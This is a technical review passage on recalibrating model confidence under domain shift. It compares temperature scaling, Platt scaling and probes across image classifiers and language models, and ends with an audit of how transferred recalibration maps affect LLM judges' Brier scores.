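With more than two classes, changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one input has logits of 20, 18 and 0, and another has logits of 3, 0 and 0. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.88 and 0.91, but at T = 2 they are 0.73 and 0.69, so the order reverses. The second input's confidence falls more because two other classes gain noticeable probability as the temperature rises, while only one does for the first input.

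In practice, the effect seems small. Kim and Kwon measured how often a network gives a random familiar image higher confidence than a random unrelated one. Temperature scaling raised this rate from 74.2% to 74.8% for a network trained on CIFAR-100, and from 81.4% to 81.7% for one trained on ImageNet.

Per-input corrections can change the ranking even with two classes, so they can affect which cases a model answers at a given coverage. In Tomani and colleagues' density-aware experiments, the same measure rose from 84.9% to 85.5% for an ImageNet network tested on objects from unfamiliar classes. Resetting a threshold could not have produced this small gain.

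## Recalibrating language models across tasks

An image classifier's confidence is easy to read off because, as *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes, its answer comes from a fixed list. A language model instead writes its answer as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and many sequences can express the same answer. Researchers use several substitutes:

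- Token probability is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote, either in the whole response or only in the final answer.
- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when someone asks how likely the answer is to be right.
- A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right.

Calibration depends on which tokens are used to compute confidence. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured the confidence of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The ECE was 0.166 when confidence was computed from the final answer's tokens and 0.053 when it was computed from the whole response. Once the reasoning has gone wrong, the model assigns high probability to the wrong final number that follows from it, so the probability of the answer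 tokens alone doesn't reveal the mistake.

Stated confidence and probes each give a single score c for the probability that the answer is right. Temperature scaling multiplies the score's log-odds, log(c/(1 − c)), by 1/T, while Platt scaling multiplies them by a and adds an offset b. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that this offset is the one degree of freedom temperature scaling lacks. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.75, but no temperature can lower it below 0.5, as an offset can.

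The shift is usually to a new task, such as writing code instead of solving maths problems. Accuracy can then change by tens of percentage points.

### An early test with mixed questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied a language model that answers questions by selecting text from a passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on five mixtures, each half SQuAD and half another dataset. It answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18 to 48% of the questions from each of the other datasets.

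At a softmax probability of 0.6, about 80% of the SQuAD answers were right, compared with about 45% of the non-SQuAD answers. No function of this probability alone can recalibrate both groups. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a random forest to predict whether an answer was right, using the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. The table shows how many questions each method could answer while keeping 80% of the answers right.

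| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 48.2% |
| Forest fitted on SQuAD | 53.7% |
| Forest fitted on SQuAD and a different new dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of right above wrong answers | 74.9% |

Labels from a dataset other than the test dataset therefore helped only a little. They helped most when the two datasets were similar, and none helped much with HotpotQA's multi-step questions. Without passage length as an input, the last forest's coverage fell from 56.1% to 51.7%, probably because length helps identify the dataset. Coverage at a fixed accuracy depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so these results don't measure calibration directly.

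### Moving a temperature to another dataset

Ma and colleagues fitted one temperature for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, where it gets 82% of the answers right, and another on the harder GSMHard, where it gets 35% right. They then applied each temperature to the other dataset and measured calibration.

| Temperature fitted on | ECE on GSM8K | ECE on GSMHard |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.166 | 0.622 |
| GSM8K (T = 1.82) | 0.080 | 0.539 |
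| GSMHard (T = 2.37) | 0.379 | 0.091 |

The temperature fitted on GSM8K reduced the error on GSMHard, but most of the error remained. The temperature fitted on GSMHard more than doubled the error on GSM8K because it lowered confidence too much. If a model is overconfident by o points and a correction lowers its confidence by d points, the remaining error is |o − d|, so the correction helps only if d is less than 2o. On GSM8K, o is about 17 points, and the GSMHard temperature lowers confidence by roughly 55 points, which is more than 2o.

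The small difference between the two temperatures can change a token's probability a lot, because the softmax here probably covers the model's whole vocabulary. For example, if the chosen token's logit is 23 higher than those of 100,000 alternatives, its probability is 0.75 at T = 1.82 and 0.14 at T = 2.37.

A temperature is also specific to the model it was fitted to. When Ma and colleagues applied the temperature fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K to Llama's answers on the same dataset, the ECE rose to 0.824. This equals Llama's accuracy, as it would if Llama's confidence were close to zero on every answer.

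In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) took four sets of factual questions and applied temperatures fitted on one set to another. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE was on average 0.089 higher than with a temperature fitted on the test dataset itself. They attribute the increase to differences in the model's accuracy across the datasets. Going by their averages, though, the ECE was about 0.15 after transfer, compared with 0.38 without scaling, so the transferred temperatures still removed more than half of the calibration error.

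The paper's own method uses no labels. It estimates confidence from the base model, the version before training to follow instructions, because base models are often better calibrated. Moving this method between datasets barely changed its ECE, but its average ECE was about 0.20 even without a move, so it was more stable than a transferred temperature but not better calibrated. The impossibility proof also applies to this method, because the method relies on the base model being calibrated on the new questions.

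Other results are also more favourable than the maths example. In Si and colleagues' artificial accuracy swap, transferred temperatures gave worse calibration than no temperature scaling. But when the same researchers applied a temperature fitted on Google search questions to two ordinary datasets, ECE fell from 0.254 to 0.064 on TriviaQA and from 0.417 to 0.124 on SQuAD.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, used Platt maps to decide how cautiously a model should word its answers. They fitted each map on one of three datasets and applied it to the other two. Averaged over five models, the calibration error of the reworded answers fell in every case, by 12% to 62%. Sometimes a map from another dataset did better than one fitted on the target dataset. They explain that a target with little miscalibration gives a weak signal for fitting, so a stronger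 correction from another dataset can work better if both datasets are miscalibrated in the same direction. By the arithmetic above, the correction must also not be too strong.

*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) suggests that the relation between confidence and correctness may be fairly stable across settings, because its method for choosing tokens worked almost as well with a map fitted on general instructions as with one fitted on the target task. The results on GSM8K and GSMHard show that this can't be true in general.

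### Trained probes

There is only weak evidence that a probe can detect a new task and adjust to it, even though it has access to much more information than a single score. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, particularly in maths, but not consistently across domains. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found highly inconsistent gains between factual recall, logic and maths.

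The direction of the error again seems to depend on difficulty. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), probes did better than other measures on a difficult new benchmark, but on an easier one they were underconfident and did worse than stated confidence for several models.

A probe can also often rank correct answers above incorrect ones after its calibration has failed. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) trained a probe only on code and used it to detect false statements in ordinary text. The probe was overconfident, but it ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 72% of the time. A Platt map fitted on labels from the new task improved the probe's calibration.

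Training a language model to state its confidence may carry over better to new tasks. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models of two sizes this way on maths problems, and both had lower ECE on science and trivia questions than with the best comparable method. The paper still describes calibration on new tasks as challenging.

### An audit of 1,176 transfers

Afrin and Shihab ran a much broader test, using language models as judges of other models' answers. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and gave a number between 0 and 1 for how correct the candidate was. The questions came from eight domains: maths, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, yes/no questions, summarisation, programming, common misconceptions and multi-step reasoning. The labels for which answers were right came mostly from automatic checks, such as running the code.

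For each judge, the researchers fitted recalibration maps on 24 questions from one domain and tested them on 24 from another. Eight domains give 56 ordered pairs, so the eight main judges (1 to 7 billion parameters) gave 448 primary transfers. Four more judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters added 224 transfers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, added 56. The researchers also repeated the 448 primary transfers with answers from a second model.

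The Brier score, here the squared difference between the judge's score and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged 0.414 before recalibration. The table shows how each method changed it in the primary transfers. A negative change is an improvement, and a transfer counts as harmed if its Brier score rose.

| Method | Mean change in Brier score | Transfers harmed | Harmed, second set of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
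| Temperature | −0.147 | 13% | 8% |
| Platt scaling | −0.052 | 34% | 24% |
| Isotonic regression | −0.078 | 33% | 22% |
| Temperature fitted on the seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% | 9% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | −0.052 | 34% | 23% |
| Platt scaling with label-shift correction | +0.023 | 49% | 59% |
| Temperature fitted on 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% | 5% |
| Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% | 11% |

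A temperature fitted on one task usually helped on another, even between tasks as different as programming and summarisation, so recalibration does not always fail under shift. The judges' stated scores were so extreme, and so often wrong, that a correction fitted on almost any domain moved them in the right direction.

The recalibrated scores were better than the raw ones but still poor. Their average Brier score was 0.267, which is worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving every answer a score of 0.5. Much of the improvement probably came from moving extreme scores towards 0.5. The average ECE also remained high, falling only from 0.393 to 0.281, although estimates from 24 questions are noisy.

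Platt scaling did harm more often than temperature scaling because its offset carries the source accuracy over to the target. In 20% of the source fits, the slope was close to zero, so the map gave nearly every answer the same score, roughly the source accuracy. If that accuracy is 10% and the target accuracy is 80%, a constant score of 0.10 has a Brier score of 0.65. A high temperature can at most move every score to 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

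If a system accepts answers with a score of at least 0.5, temperature scaling never changes which answers it accepts, but a Platt map fitted on the other domains reduced the share accepted from 74% to 37%.

Source-fitted Platt scaling harmed stronger judges on average. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with a better Brier score, 0.299, but Platt scaling worsened it by 0.018 and did harm in 55% of the transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the score from 0.232 to 0.284. A judge with better scores has less error to correct, so a correction fitted on another task can more easily make it worse. Afrin and Shihab call this trend suggestive because they tested few strong judges.

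### Why the label-free corrections did not help

Importance weighting did not change the results of Platt scaling because the weights were almost equal. A classifier that used the words in the questions could distinguish source from target almost perfectly, so no source question resembled the target enough to receive extra weight. Because every source question was about equally unlike the target, the high effective sample size (23.9 out of 24) does not suggest that the weighting was reliable, as it usually would.

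Afrin and Shihab conclude that the source and target texts barely overlap, at least in the words they use. The tasks clearly differ, but the test is a weak measure of overlap because the classifier had only 24 source and 16 target questions to learn from. With thousands of possible words, it could probably separate even similar sets of that size. Describing the questions differently, such as by the judge's internal features, might reveal more overlap.

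Label-shift correction had worked in the simulations of pure label shift, but it made the average result worse on the real tasks with both sets of answers, evidently because a new task changes more than the proportion of right answers.

The difference in accuracy between source and target also did not reliably predict how Platt scaling would change the Brier score. The correlation was 0.25 on the first set of answers (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) and 0.09 on the second. On both sets, the judge's raw error on a few labelled target questions was a better predictor of the error after recalibration.

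### How far the audit's results extend

Each transfer uses 24 questions for fitting and 24 for testing, so any single result is very uncertain. The averages are more reliable, but the 448 primary transfers reuse the same eight judges and eight domains, so they provide much less evidence than 448 independent transfers would. The 95% interval for the share of transfers harmed by source-fitted temperature is 2% to 26%. Larger fitting sets might reduce the damage from Platt scaling, because they would produce fewer nearly constant maps.

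The answers came from small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which make many mistakes that a current model would not. Only one of the judges was a frontier model. The audit also covers only stated confidence, which depends on the wording of the request. Across paraphrases of the request, the share of replies with no usable number ranged from 2% to 11%, although the main conclusions stayed the same. Token probabilities could behave differently, as the results on GSM8K suggest.

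### What a few target labels buy

A temperature fitted on 16 labelled questions from the target was the best method in the audit. It remained best or tied for best when Afrin and Shihab split the questions in ten different ways. Its advantage over source-fitted temperature was small, and the intervals for the share of transfers harmed overlap widely. Target labels helped Platt scaling more, reducing the share of transfers harmed from 34% to 12%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling fitted on target labels lowered the Brier score by 0.052 and harmed none of the transfers.

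Sixteen labels are enough to fit a temperature because it is a single number. Suppose a judge gives every answer a score of 0.95, but only 60% are right. This miscalibration adds (0.95 − 0.60)², or about 0.12, to its Brier score. A temperature fitted on 16 labels moves the judge's score to roughly the share of right answers in that sample. That share varies by chance, which adds about 0.6 × 0.4 / 16 = 0.015 to the Brier score on average, so the fit removes almost 90% of the error from miscalibration. If the judge used two scores and the map had a separate parameter for each, each parameter would depend on only eight labels, and the error due to chance would double.

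The calculation also shows that 16 labels can be too few when a model is rarely wrong. A model that is right 96% of the time makes no mistakes in about half of all samples of 16, and a temperature fitted to such a sample would push its confidence towards 1. Ma and colleagues found that 50 labels substantially improved calibration on all three of their maths datasets, but the easier datasets needed more labels for stable results. They suggest including more wrong answers in the fitting data, although the recalibration map would then have to account for their higher proportion.

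*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) recommends fitting a new temperature on a small labelled set for every new dataset. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) uses labels from the new task without refitting anything. Its calibrator, trained on three language models and ten datasets, receives a series of labelled examples from the new task and learns from which ones the language model gets right or wrong. Training excludes the calibrator's predictions on the earliest examples, because including them makes it memorise how accurate models are on particular tasks and generalise poorly.

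One could also use target labels to test whether a source-fitted map has failed. Afrin and Shihab built such a test from the lower bound based on the drop in accuracy. It estimates the bound from labelled samples, subtracts an allowance for chance, and reports a failure if the result still exceeds 0.10. With six candidate maps, 95% confidence and n labels from each domain, the allowance is

6 · √(log(560) / 2n)

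The researchers measured the test's performance on simulated data with known calibration errors, except in the first row, which comes from the real transfers.

| Labels per domain | Allowance for chance | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.67 | 0% |
| 128 | 0.94 | 0% |
| 512 | 0.47 | 2% |
| 1,024 | 0.33 | 13% |

A difference in accuracy can't exceed 1, so the test can never detect a failure with 16 labels. It raised no false alarms, but it missed 87% of the failures even with 1,024 labels.

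Part of the problem is that the test compares the target with the source. If target labels are available, one can instead compare accuracy on the target with the mean recalibrated score there. This requires only a third of the allowance, or 0.11 with 1,024 labels. With 16 labels, the gap would have to reach 0.99 to count as a failure even under this simpler test, so it makes more sense to use those labels to fit a temperature.
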